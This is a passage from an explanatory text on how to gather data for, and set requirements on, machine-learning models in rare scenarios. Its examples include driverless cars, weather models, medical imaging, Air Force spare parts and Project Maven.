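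Even a large fleet may take a long time to record many examples of a rare event. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At that rate, a fleet would encounter an event that happens once in ten million miles about every five weeks, and would need about 96 years to encounter it 1,000 times. The team should count encounters rather than images, because frames from one video are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, ten encounters of ten seconds each give 1,000 images.

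### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team can estimate how often it will meet something new without knowing what the new thing is. Suppose it has logged 1,000 unusual events on the road and sorted them into types, such as a mattress in the lane or a loose horse. If $n_1$ is the number of types that it has seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of events, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new type is

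$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{1000} = 4\%.$$

Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because, if we remove each of the 1,000 events from the log in turn, we find 40 whose type does not appear among the other 999. Each of these 40 would have been a surprise if it had come last, and there is no reason to expect the next event to be more or less likely to be a surprise than one from the log.

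The algebra gives the same answer. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, it is missing from $N$ events with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected chance that the next event is a new type is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. The expected value of $n_1/N$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, which is almost identical when $N$ is large. The estimate doesn't require guessing the total number of types, because that number doesn't appear in either sum.

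The estimate assumes that the events are independent and that the next one comes from the same conditions as the rest. A team cannot use a log made in summer to estimate the chance of a new type of event in January. If three cars film the same mattress and the team logs three events, a type seen once is counted as seen three times, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how narrowly the team defines the types. A team that files everything under "debris" will find few types that occur only once, while a team that separates mattresses by colour will find many.

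Even a good estimate gives only the combined chance of all the unseen types, so the 4% could consist of harmless oddities or include something deadly. If no type has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this is not evidence of safety, which requires a separate calculation about trials without failures. The estimate is most useful for deciding when to stop collecting. If the log grows to 10,000 events and 100 types have occurred once, the chance of a new type has fallen to 1%, and the next 1,000 events should include about ten, or slightly fewer, of types the team has never seen.

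### Collecting where the rare scenario is common

The cheapest way to get examples of a rare scenario is often to record where and when it is more common. A scenario that appears once in 10,000 records nationally may appear once in 100 on a mountain pass in January. Collecting 1,000 examples there would take about 100,000 records instead of 10 million.

In *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training*, Gadd and Martini describe how the University of Oxford collected such data. Researchers drove one instrumented Range Rover for thousands of kilometres at five places in England and Scotland. An estate in the Scottish Highlands had gravel tracks, sandy beaches and more regular snow, and the New Forest had horses and cattle that wander onto public roads. In London, a professional driving instructor explained each decision aloud while driving, which gave the researchers continuous labels for the video.

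Cameras and lasers can fail in bad weather, so the car also carried a scanning radar. Microphones in the wheel arches recorded the sound of the ground for use in poor light. If data are scarce because the usual sensor fails in a given condition, recording more hours with that sensor won't help much.

Targeted collection links a rare scenario to the place where the team recorded it. If every picture of a horse on the road comes from the New Forest, a model can learn to rely on the heath instead of the horse, as with the backgrounds in the animal photographs. Gadd and Martini reduced this risk by repeating some categories across sites, so that tarmac, for instance, also appears in the Scottish data. They do not report the accuracy of a model trained on the data, so how much these precautions help still needs testing.

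### Searching recordings that already exist

A fleet's recordings may already contain unnoticed examples of the rare scenario. People can't watch all of ten million clips, so engineers use a program to pick out candidates for people to check. The program might look for hard braking, disagreement between two sensors, or images that resemble a few known examples, as in the method of Kothawade and colleagues.

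When a scenario is rare, even a good program can pick out far more false examples than real ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million clips show the scenario, and that the program finds 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It picks out 900 real examples and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one candidate in 100 is real. People have to check about 100,900 clips, which is a lot of work even though it is only about 1% of the archive. If engineers can reduce the false alarm rate to 0.01%, people have to check only about 1,900 clips.

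The 100 clips that the program missed are a harder problem, because they probably aren't a random sample. A program that searches for cyclists at night is likely to miss the ones who look least like the cyclists it was built to recognize, and those may be the most useful examples for training the model.

Developers can also search for conditions that nobody has named. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this, developed at Bosch, the car-parts maker. The method was applied to about 20,000 records, mostly from European highways. The records came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Experts first listed conditions that might make the system miss an object, such as another vehicle partly hiding it. The procedure then has four steps.

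1. Calculate from training data how often the system misses an object under each combination of the listed conditions.
2. For each object in new data, calculate how surprising the result is. The system missing a car in plain view, for example, would be surprising.
3. Select scenes with more surprises than the threshold predicts. At a threshold of 5%, a scene with 20 objects should contain one, so the method selects it if it contains two or more.
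4. Ask experts to look at the selected scenes and name any condition that was missing from the list. Add it, recalculate, and see whether the number of surprising scenes falls.

One selected scene showed cars loaded on a trailer, but it also contained labelling errors. A search for surprising scenes will find such errors along with real conditions. A scene may also be surprising by coincidence. If the objects in a scene were independent, about 26% of ordinary scenes with 20 objects would contain at least two surprises at the 5% threshold. The experts therefore do much of the work of separating real conditions from errors and coincidences, and the method can learn about a new condition only after someone has labelled the data for it.

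### Building the scenario in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates a scene from explicit rules about light, movement and geometry. It can generate a thousand scenes of a child running into the road without endangering anyone. Because the program places the objects in each scene, it can also label every pixel automatically.

Artificial fog shows how simple the rules can be. For a point at distance $d$, the usual formula mixes the colour in clear air, $J$, with the colour of the fog, $A$:

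$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

The number $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. At $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, or visibility of about 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its own colour, and the other 78% comes from the fog. Engineers can apply the formula to any clear photograph if they know the distance to each point. The formula alone doesn't add a wet road, droplets on the lens or the spreading glare of oncoming headlights.

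In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), Beery, Liu and colleagues tested simulated examples for wildlife cameras. Deer were a rare class in their real training images, and they used game engines to place artificial deer in natural scenery. Adding simulated deer considerably reduced errors on real ones, and accuracy improved as the researchers added more. The largest gains came when pose, lighting and the deer themselves varied widely.

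A network trained on simulated images can learn features of the simulation. If simulated deer have sharper edges than real ones, and only the deer class has simulated images, the network can use sharp edges to identify deer, a shortcut like those that misled networks about birds and hospitals. A team can reduce this risk by simulating common animals too. It should also test the network on real images, but if it has only 30 of deer, it may want the same images for training. Keeping most of them for testing is usually sensible, because simulated images can replace real ones in training but can't show that the network works on real deer.

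### Generated images and video

Since about 2022, teams have increasingly used generative models to obtain data for rare scenarios. A generative model learns from a large collection of real images and then produces new ones to match a description. It learns what fog looks like from photographs, so nobody has to program the optics. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows how Nuro, a maker of driverless vehicles, uses this approach, and gives an example of a synthetic scene, generated from a written description, that filled a gap in the company's coverage.

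In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) generated driving videos from layouts of roads and vehicles, including videos of difficult conditions that recordings seldom contain. Adding these videos to real training data improved detection of lanes and other vehicles, and reduced the models' weakness on rare cases. The researchers work at Nvidia, which makes the generator, so an outside test would be welcome.

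*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding generated images to real tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs improved accuracy for groups with few real images, especially at hospitals or in populations that had not supplied the training data. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2023) also reports gains for skin disease when real images were scarce. But those gains levelled off as the researchers added more generated images, and were substantially smaller than the gains from adding real ones.

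An image generator trained on 50 photographs of a rare rash and thousands of other photographs can vary the lighting, the skin tone and the part of the body, because the other photographs include that variation. It cannot reliably generate a form of the rash that none of the 50 patients had. Ten thousand generated images may therefore contain little more information about the disease than the 50 real ones, although they may contain much more about the circumstances in which a doctor might photograph it.

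Generated images can also have the wrong labels. A simulator records where it places a pedestrian, but an image generator prompted for a pedestrian half hidden by a van may leave the pedestrian out. An expert in the field, preferably a clinician for medical images, has to check a sample, because an image that looks convincing to an engineer can show something that no patient has.

### Can a model learn the worst case from milder ones?

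A team would not need to obtain data for rare, extreme scenarios if a model trained on many moderate cases could handle them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is possible but so rare that the records contain no example of it.

Researchers couldn't wait for a storm unlike any in the historical record, so they removed storms from the record instead. They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on the full record and another on the record without the strongest tropical cyclones. For other versions, they removed the strongest cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then used every version to forecast later cyclones of the highest category.

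The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. Its training data included many weaker storms, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did better, forecasting the strongest storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual overall score did not reveal this difference.

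This makes distant examples of a rare event more attractive than mild local ones. For a city that has never had a severe ice storm, another country's ice storms may be more useful training data than the city's own frosts. However, the experiment covers only one model and one kind of weather. The atmosphere follows the same physics over every ocean, so weather data may transfer between regions better than data on spare parts or skin diseases.

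Newer models do well on cyclones when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two operational models outperformed a leading physics-based forecast, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used in their original training, even after further training on other data. ERA5 is too coarse to show the full strength of the strongest storms, so the models seem to be limited partly by how well the data describe extremes, and not only by how many extremes the data contain.

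#### Making storms that have not happened

Weather researchers can also simulate extreme events with physics-based climate models. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance per run would take about 10,000 ordinary runs to produce. Rare-event sampling needs fewer because it copies the runs that are closest to producing the event. Suppose the event develops through four stages, and a run has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before. Researchers start 1,000 runs, keep the 100 or so that reach the first stage, and make ten slightly altered copies of each. After repeating this through all four stages, they have about 100 extreme events from 4,000 partial runs, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would produce an average of 0.4.

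The main difficulty is recognising early which runs are likely to produce an extreme event. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an AI forecast to choose which runs to copy and a physics-based model to simulate the weather. The AI only has to predict which runs are heading towards an extreme, not the extreme itself. Many of the final storms will come from copies of the same run, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent examples.

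*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to steer a simulation of a real storm toward a chosen outcome by repeatedly adjusting its starting conditions. The weather model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any starting value would alter the result, and therefore which adjustments bring the storm closer to that outcome. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. (Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm.) The method produced similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

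The method's proposed uses include synthetic training data, emergency planning and insurance. It finds storms that are possible according to the weather model, so a model that handles extremes badly could produce a storm that would not occur in nature. A second weather model, preferably one built on physics, could rerun the same starting conditions as a check before anyone trains on the result.

### Making misses cost more

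When a team has a few real examples and no way to get more, it can change what the training algorithm tries to achieve. In a yes-or-no task, engineers can multiply the penalty for a miss by a weight $r$. If the true probability of the rare event is $p$, the best policy is then to raise an alarm whenever

$$r\,p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

When misses and false alarms are penalized equally, the model raises an alarm only if the event is more likely than not. If a miss is penalized 99 times as heavily as a false alarm ($r = 99$), the model raises an alarm once the event's probability reaches 1%. This increases recall but lowers precision, which can be worthwhile where misses do serious harm, but it gives the model no new information about the event.

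The US Air Force faces a version of this choice when it packs spare parts for flying units going abroad. Each kit is meant to keep a unit going for 30 days, so the Air Force has to predict which parts will fail. The RAND study *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024) compared machine-learning models with the Air Force's existing software on records from the A-10C attack aircraft. The existing software, which assumes a probability distribution for failures, made poor predictions for many parts. The machine-learning model predicted failures better, which made it much more cost-effective. However, updating the existing method with data came quite close to the same performance, so much of the gain seems to have come simply from using the records.

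Staff had to extract those records by hand through drop-down lists and nested menus, then clean them. The researchers think that only a proof of concept is practical until the Air Force builds a better system. In August 2026, officials still described most of the service's AI work on maintenance as experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

For parts that fail rarely and unpredictably, Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the penalty so that the model tends to overpredict, relying on overpredictions from a Poisson distribution (a standard formula for counts of rare events), or predicting the time until a part fails. Suppose a part failed six times in 12,000 flight hours, or 0.0005 times an hour. A squadron that flies 1,000 hours in 30 days should then expect an average of 0.5 failures, and the Poisson formula gives the chance that a kit holds enough spares.

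| Spares in the kit | Enough at 1,000 flight hours | Enough at 3,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 22% |
| 1 | 91% | 56% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 4 | more than 99.9% | 98% |

A model that scores points only for predicting the exact number of failures will predict zero, because zero is the most likely number. It will be right 61% of the time and leave the squadron short the other 39%. If being one part short costs $c_s$ and carrying one part too many costs $c_e$, the planner should pack the smallest number of spares that is enough with a probability of at least

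$$\frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}.$$

If a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, that is 95%, and the kit needs two spares.

When failures are scarce, predicting the time to failure helps because the model can also learn from parts that haven't failed. A pump that has run for 2,000 hours without failing is evidence that such pumps can last at least that long. Most of the 12,000 hours in the example would come from parts that never broke.

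The right-hand column of the table shows that the kit needs four spares if a war triples the flying and changes nothing else. But combat may damage parts that almost never fail in peacetime, and planners can't estimate how often from peacetime records. Zhang and colleagues warn that machine learning cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, and that truly rare failures, which the models estimate badly, may be more common in war. An article on the study in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) adds that planners will need further assumptions and policy decisions to account for the gap. Regular retraining would help as wartime records arrive, but not with the first kit, which the squadron packs before it leaves.

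### Staged events, and Waymo's school buses

Some rare scenarios are easy to stage. For example, a team can park a bus, switch on its warning lights and drive past it repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. The team knows the correct response in advance, and a safety driver can take over. Unlike simulated examples, these are real, but they contain only what the organisers thought to include.

Waymo tried this in Austin, Texas, in December 2025. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped until the signals are off. Some of Waymo's driverless cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The cars already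 had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive past.

The first event Waymo knows of took place on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a case in Atlanta, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. After the update, the cars no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, and by then it had linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

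The school district counted more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the district's lawyers, listed 19 since the start of the school year. The district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could see failures that Waymo's monitoring might miss. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined.

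The district then offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district brought seven buses from different makers for a four-hour session. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company had worked with the district on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director said that after the session, "they had another two or three violations". The total number of violations had reached 24 by the middle of January.

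Using several makes of bus was a sensible way to add variety, since their lights may differ. But if Waymo's account is right, the original fault was in judging whether the car was in another vehicle's way, not in recognising the lights. The car may never need to make that judgement in a quiet parking lot. Staged data would also have been more useful before the August release than after it. A team that reruns a set of rare encounters on every new version has some chance of noticing when a change meant to improve ordinary driving makes the car mishandle one of them.

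At least one later violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport-accident investigator. With more pictures of buses in its training data, the car might not have needed to send the query, but the immediate error was the assistant's.

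In November 2026, NHTSA looked at the case again and opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The review is not a finding that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the update was much longer, so most violations could have come after the update even if they had become less frequent. For example, if there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it (invented numbers), the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9.

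Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That would be a marked improvement on the autumn of 2025, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation doesn't lead to a citation unless a camera or police officer records it.

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks on freeways. According to its filing with NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June 2026, began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the cars off the state's freeways again in November. Waymo said the order came after its cars had recently encountered construction zones on Highway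 101. Roadworks are common, but crews lay out the cones, signs and closed lanes differently each time, so a fleet can have thousands of examples and still come across an arrangement unlike any of them.

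## What can an acceptable average hide?

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than its record with school buses. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That period includes the months of the school-bus violations, but when Waymo filed its recall, it had not linked the fault to any collisions, so the violations don't appear in a count of crashes. Even a few collisions would hardly have changed a rate over 270 million miles.

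### When the weights change

A change in the operational profile can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for the training sets in the Atlanta experiment. For example, of two hypothetical models that detect obstacles on the road, model A might be somewhat better in clear weather and model B far better in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average with 10% fog | Average with 50% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
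| Model A | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 89.8% | 89% |

If $f$ is the share of driving that takes place in fog, the averages in per cent are

$$A_A(f) = 95 - 45f, \qquad A_B(f) = 90 - 2f.$$

They are equal when $f = 5/43$, or about 11.6%. A team that expects 10% fog would choose model A, but in a slightly foggier region it would choose B. The choice hardly matters near that point, but it matters more further away. Choosing B for a place with no fog loses 5 points of accuracy, while choosing A for a place with constant fog loses 38. A team that is unsure of its profile should probably take B, even though A has the higher average at the team's best guess of 10% fog.

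If one model is better in every scenario, it ranks higher however the scenarios are weighted. This is common, because models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an exception in experiments with coloured digits and satellite photographs. When many of the training labels were wrong, the models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower on unfamiliar data. Stopping training before the models memorised the wrong labels prevented this reversal.

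The way researchers score a scenario can also cause a reversal. AI weather models usually beat physics-based ones on average, but an earlier study found them worse at forecasting record heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes that finding. The AI models in such comparisons gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which pulls a forecast towards the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 39°C, which is too low to predict a record of 42°C. The physics-based forecast was a single simulated outcome, so it could reach 42°C.

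Wessel and colleagues compared how well systems that each issue a range of forecasts predicted heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the better of two AI systems beat the physics-based one by 25% on overall temperature and by 24% on the probability of a record. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all of the physics-based system's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI system.

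A statistically corrected version of the physics-based system missed about as few records as the AI systems did, but its probabilities implied about 39% more records than occurred. Someone who forecast a record every day would miss none, so a score that covers only the days with records favors forecasting too many. The same problem arises if a team sets a minimum score for "images with a pedestrian", since a model that reports a pedestrian in every image would pass. Engineers should define a scenario by its conditions, such as darkness, and count both misses and false alarms within it.

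### How far to trust the Maven figures

The mix of images that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video and satellite images, had to handle changed suddenly in 2022. Much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East, but the programme now had to find Russian tanks in Ukraine. At first the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", the reporter Katrina Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Engineers collected more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight.

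Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast about Manson's reporting, gives more detail on the accuracy figures above. Maven's 60% was for recognising a tank, which people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did correctly about 84% of the time. Experts told Manson that the drop to 30% could come from snow or cloud in the image, or from searching for a new type of object.

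The 60% means little without the share of images that were snowy or cloudy, which Bloomberg didn't give. If that share was 20%, and Maven was right on 30% of those images, it must have been right on 67.5% of the others. Its average would then fall to about 49% in a winter when half the images are snowy or cloudy. Cloud also hides tanks from people, and Bloomberg gave no human figure for snow, so we can't tell from the podcast whether bad weather widens the gap between people and Maven.

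There are other reasons for caution. Bloomberg did not define a correct identification or give the number of images. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the corps had shown her the system in an unclassified demonstration, not a test. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book on Maven, Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality and the hundreds of interviews behind it, but notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that officials may have given her a curated view. Officials who wanted to make the system look good would be unlikely to choose a figure as low as 60%, which is some reason to believe it.

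Earlier accuracy figures for Maven conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials. According to Kraus, the special operators who received the early software found it useless and disconnected it. Even after it had started to help them, he reports, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be correct if one is recall and the other precision, or if the conditions differed, but neither source defines its measure clearly enough to check this.

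The 2024 figures are also old. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. That claim is about the whole software platform, which combines detections with many other sources of data, and CSIS gives no new figure for recognising a tank. The drop in snow is believable because controlled experiments, such as the one on satellite views of Atlanta, have found drops of similar size, but the exact percentages aren't a sound basis for judging Maven today.

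### Groups that nobody has labelled

In the Maven case, somebody knew that snow was a problem, but a team can't calculate a separate score for a group of cases it has never identified. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) say that data have hidden stratification when they contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse.

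Their most worrying example is a model for detecting pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its ranking score was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube inserted to let the air out. The score was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

A patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually safe, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall score looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. If a hospital used the model to screen new arrivals, almost none of those with a pneumothorax would have a drain, and the relevant score would be close to 0.77. Here too, the change in use changes how much each group counts toward the average.

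The same paper describes a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of subtle ones. Fractures through the neck made up 13% of the 643 cases but, by these figures, about seven of the roughly 12 that the model missed. The model is still good at finding these fractures. But a tired doctor is also likely to overlook subtle fractures, so a model that misses the same ones helps less than its average suggests.

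Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but this finds only the subtypes on the list. An expert can instead study the errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but might overlook a pattern that occurs in a handful of images. A program can also sort the images into clusters by the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax images in the cluster with more errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. On bone X-rays, the clusters were almost useless. Images with metal implants, which the model classified well, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

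*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that clustering can fail because training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the answer, such as small differences in how a machine took the X-ray. That variation may then be missing from the network's internal features even when it causes errors. The paper adds that hospital records often don't contain these differences either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise finds that the groups on which a model fails often don't match the information developers have about their images.

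Programs that estimate a model's accuracy without labels don't solve this problem, because they are least reliable where a team most needs them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such programs and found that they worked reasonably well on groups without a misleading shortcut, but failed on data where the groups came from one, such as drains for pneumothorax.

Many cars now brake automatically for pedestrians, and an acceptable average for these systems could hide failures to detect people in reflective clothing. A list of test conditions would naturally include darkness, but it might omit reflective clothing because people wear it to be seen. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, suggests that such clothing can make people invisible to some of these systems. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian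 Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) also found that it sometimes interferes with detection at night. Roadside workers, who spend their shifts next to moving traffic, would be a small part of any average.

### When errors in rare scenarios do more harm

Automatic braking also shows how an average can hide the conditions in which a system doesn't help. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 crashes, which found that cars with the system hit pedestrians 27% less often than the same models without it. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but the system made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

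More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If the system prevents no deaths in those crashes and a third of all other pedestrian deaths, it prevents at most about 22% overall. High speed limits probably lower that figure further, because faster impacts are more likely to kill. The 27% is correct for crashes, but a buyer who reads it as a 27% lower chance of killing somebody will be too optimistic.

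The harm from an error can also depend on where it happens, and accuracy weighted only by frequency doesn't reflect that difference. In Bateman and Manson's interview, Manson says military planners expect to accept more mistakes from targeting algorithms at sea than in a city. In a declared war zone at sea, most of what the algorithm finds would be enemy ships, whereas a mistake in a city is likely to kill civilians.

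### What form should the requirement take?

Engineers can build harm into the average. Let $h_i$ be the harm from one error in scenario $i$, compared with an error in ordinary conditions. The expected harm per case is then

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, h_i\, (1 - a_i),$$

and the requirement sets a maximum for $H$. For the two models with 10% fog, $H$ is $0.045 + 0.05h$ for A and $0.09 + 0.012h$ for B, where $h$ is the relative harm of an error in fog. Model B is better as soon as $h$ exceeds about 1.18. An error in fog only has to be about a fifth worse than an error in clear weather for the choice to flip.

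A harm-weighted average can be acceptable even when the model fails completely in a rare scenario. Suppose snowy nights make up 0.1% of driving and an error on one does 20 times the usual harm. A model that fails every time on snowy nights adds $0.001 \times 20 = 0.02$ to $H$, which it can offset by being two percentage points more accurate the rest of the time. If that is unacceptable, the requirement needs a scenario floor.

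A team can also check for large errors without defining scenarios, by averaging the error over only the worst cases, say the 5% of test cases with the largest errors. Insurers and banks use the same idea for large losses. In an invented example, one system's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is wrong by 1 metre in 95% of cases and by 20 metres in the rest, while a second system's is always wrong by 2 metres. The first has a slightly lower average error, 1.95 metres, but its average over the worst 5% is 20 metres, compared with 2 metres for the second.

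This method works only if errors vary in size. If each answer is either right or wrong, the worst 5% of cases are all errors for any model that errs 10% of the time. The method can protect a group that nobody has labelled if the model's errors on that group are large, but it doesn't identify which conditions a driver should avoid.

| Requirement | What it rewards | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | gains in common scenarios, often the cheapest ones to make | rare failures stay hidden, and the result depends on the profile |
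| Harm-weighted average | fewer harmful errors | someone has to put a number on each harm |
| Scenario floor | gains in the weakest scenario | scarce data, and no credit for gains elsewhere |
| Average over the worst few per cent | fewer very large errors | a big test set, since 1,000 cases leave only 50 to average and a few wrong labels can dominate them |
| Average with a floor | good general accuracy without a disastrous scenario | the cost of a floor, and a risk that no model passes |

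Models A and B show that last risk. If the team requires an average of 90% with a floor of 80%, and expects 10% fog, A falls below the floor and B misses the average by 0.2 points. To choose either model, the team would have to relax one requirement, and it would be odd to give up 38 points of accuracy in fog to avoid a 0.2-point shortfall in the average. The team could also train for the worst group or collect more images.

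Developers respond to what a requirement measures. In 2019 IIHS began requiring a good result in a daytime pedestrian test for its safety awards. Two years later, the share of tested models that offered pedestrian braking had risen from three in five to nearly nine in ten. Performance in the dark did not count toward the awards. IIHS then tested eight small SUVs in full darkness, and most did clearly worse than by day. The exception used only radar, which doesn't need light, and it had the worst daytime result of the eight.

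*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports the first night ratings from IIHS, published in August 2022. In AAA's tests, the systems avoided no collisions at night in 2019 and 60% by 2025. Some of that improvement would have come anyway, because some newer cars were already doing better in the dark before the ratings existed. But buyers couldn't have favored cars that did better at night without a separate score for night.

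### The case for plain averages

Floors have drawbacks that a plain average avoids. Data for a weak scenario are often scarce and expensive, and moving effort there can make the model worse in the conditions where people mostly use it. In the earlier invented case where fog was four times as difficult, the mix that minimised the worst error doubled the average error.

Pedestrian braking supports this side. If regulators had banned it until it worked on unlit roads, people would have gone without a 27% reduction in crashes while they waited. That is a strong argument against an absolute performance floor, but it does not work against a floor that compares the system with the alternative. Pedestrian braking would have passed a rule that the system must not make any scenario more dangerous than driving without it, since the study found no difference in the dark, although with a sample of that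 size the study could have missed a small increase in risk. IIHS asked regulators to require braking that works in the dark on all new cars, and did not ask for a ban.

Deciding how to divide the scenarios is harder. Model B is 88% accurate in fog, which passes a floor of 80%. Suppose a fifth of the fog is thick and the rest is haze, and B is 60% accurate in thick fog and 95% accurate in haze. Its overall accuracy in fog is still 88%, but B fails if the team lists thick fog separately. A developer can therefore get a model past the floor by merging scenarios. If the scenarios are split too finely, though, a good model may fail one by chance. A model that is truly 90% accurate in each of 50 scenarios, with 40 test images for each, has a 54% chance of scoring below 80% in at least one of them.

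This is a good reason to fix a short list of scenarios before anyone sees the results, but a weaker reason to prefer averages. A plain average needs no boundaries, but it needs the right proportions of cases, which are often also a guess. For models A and B, a small error in the share of fog changed the answer.

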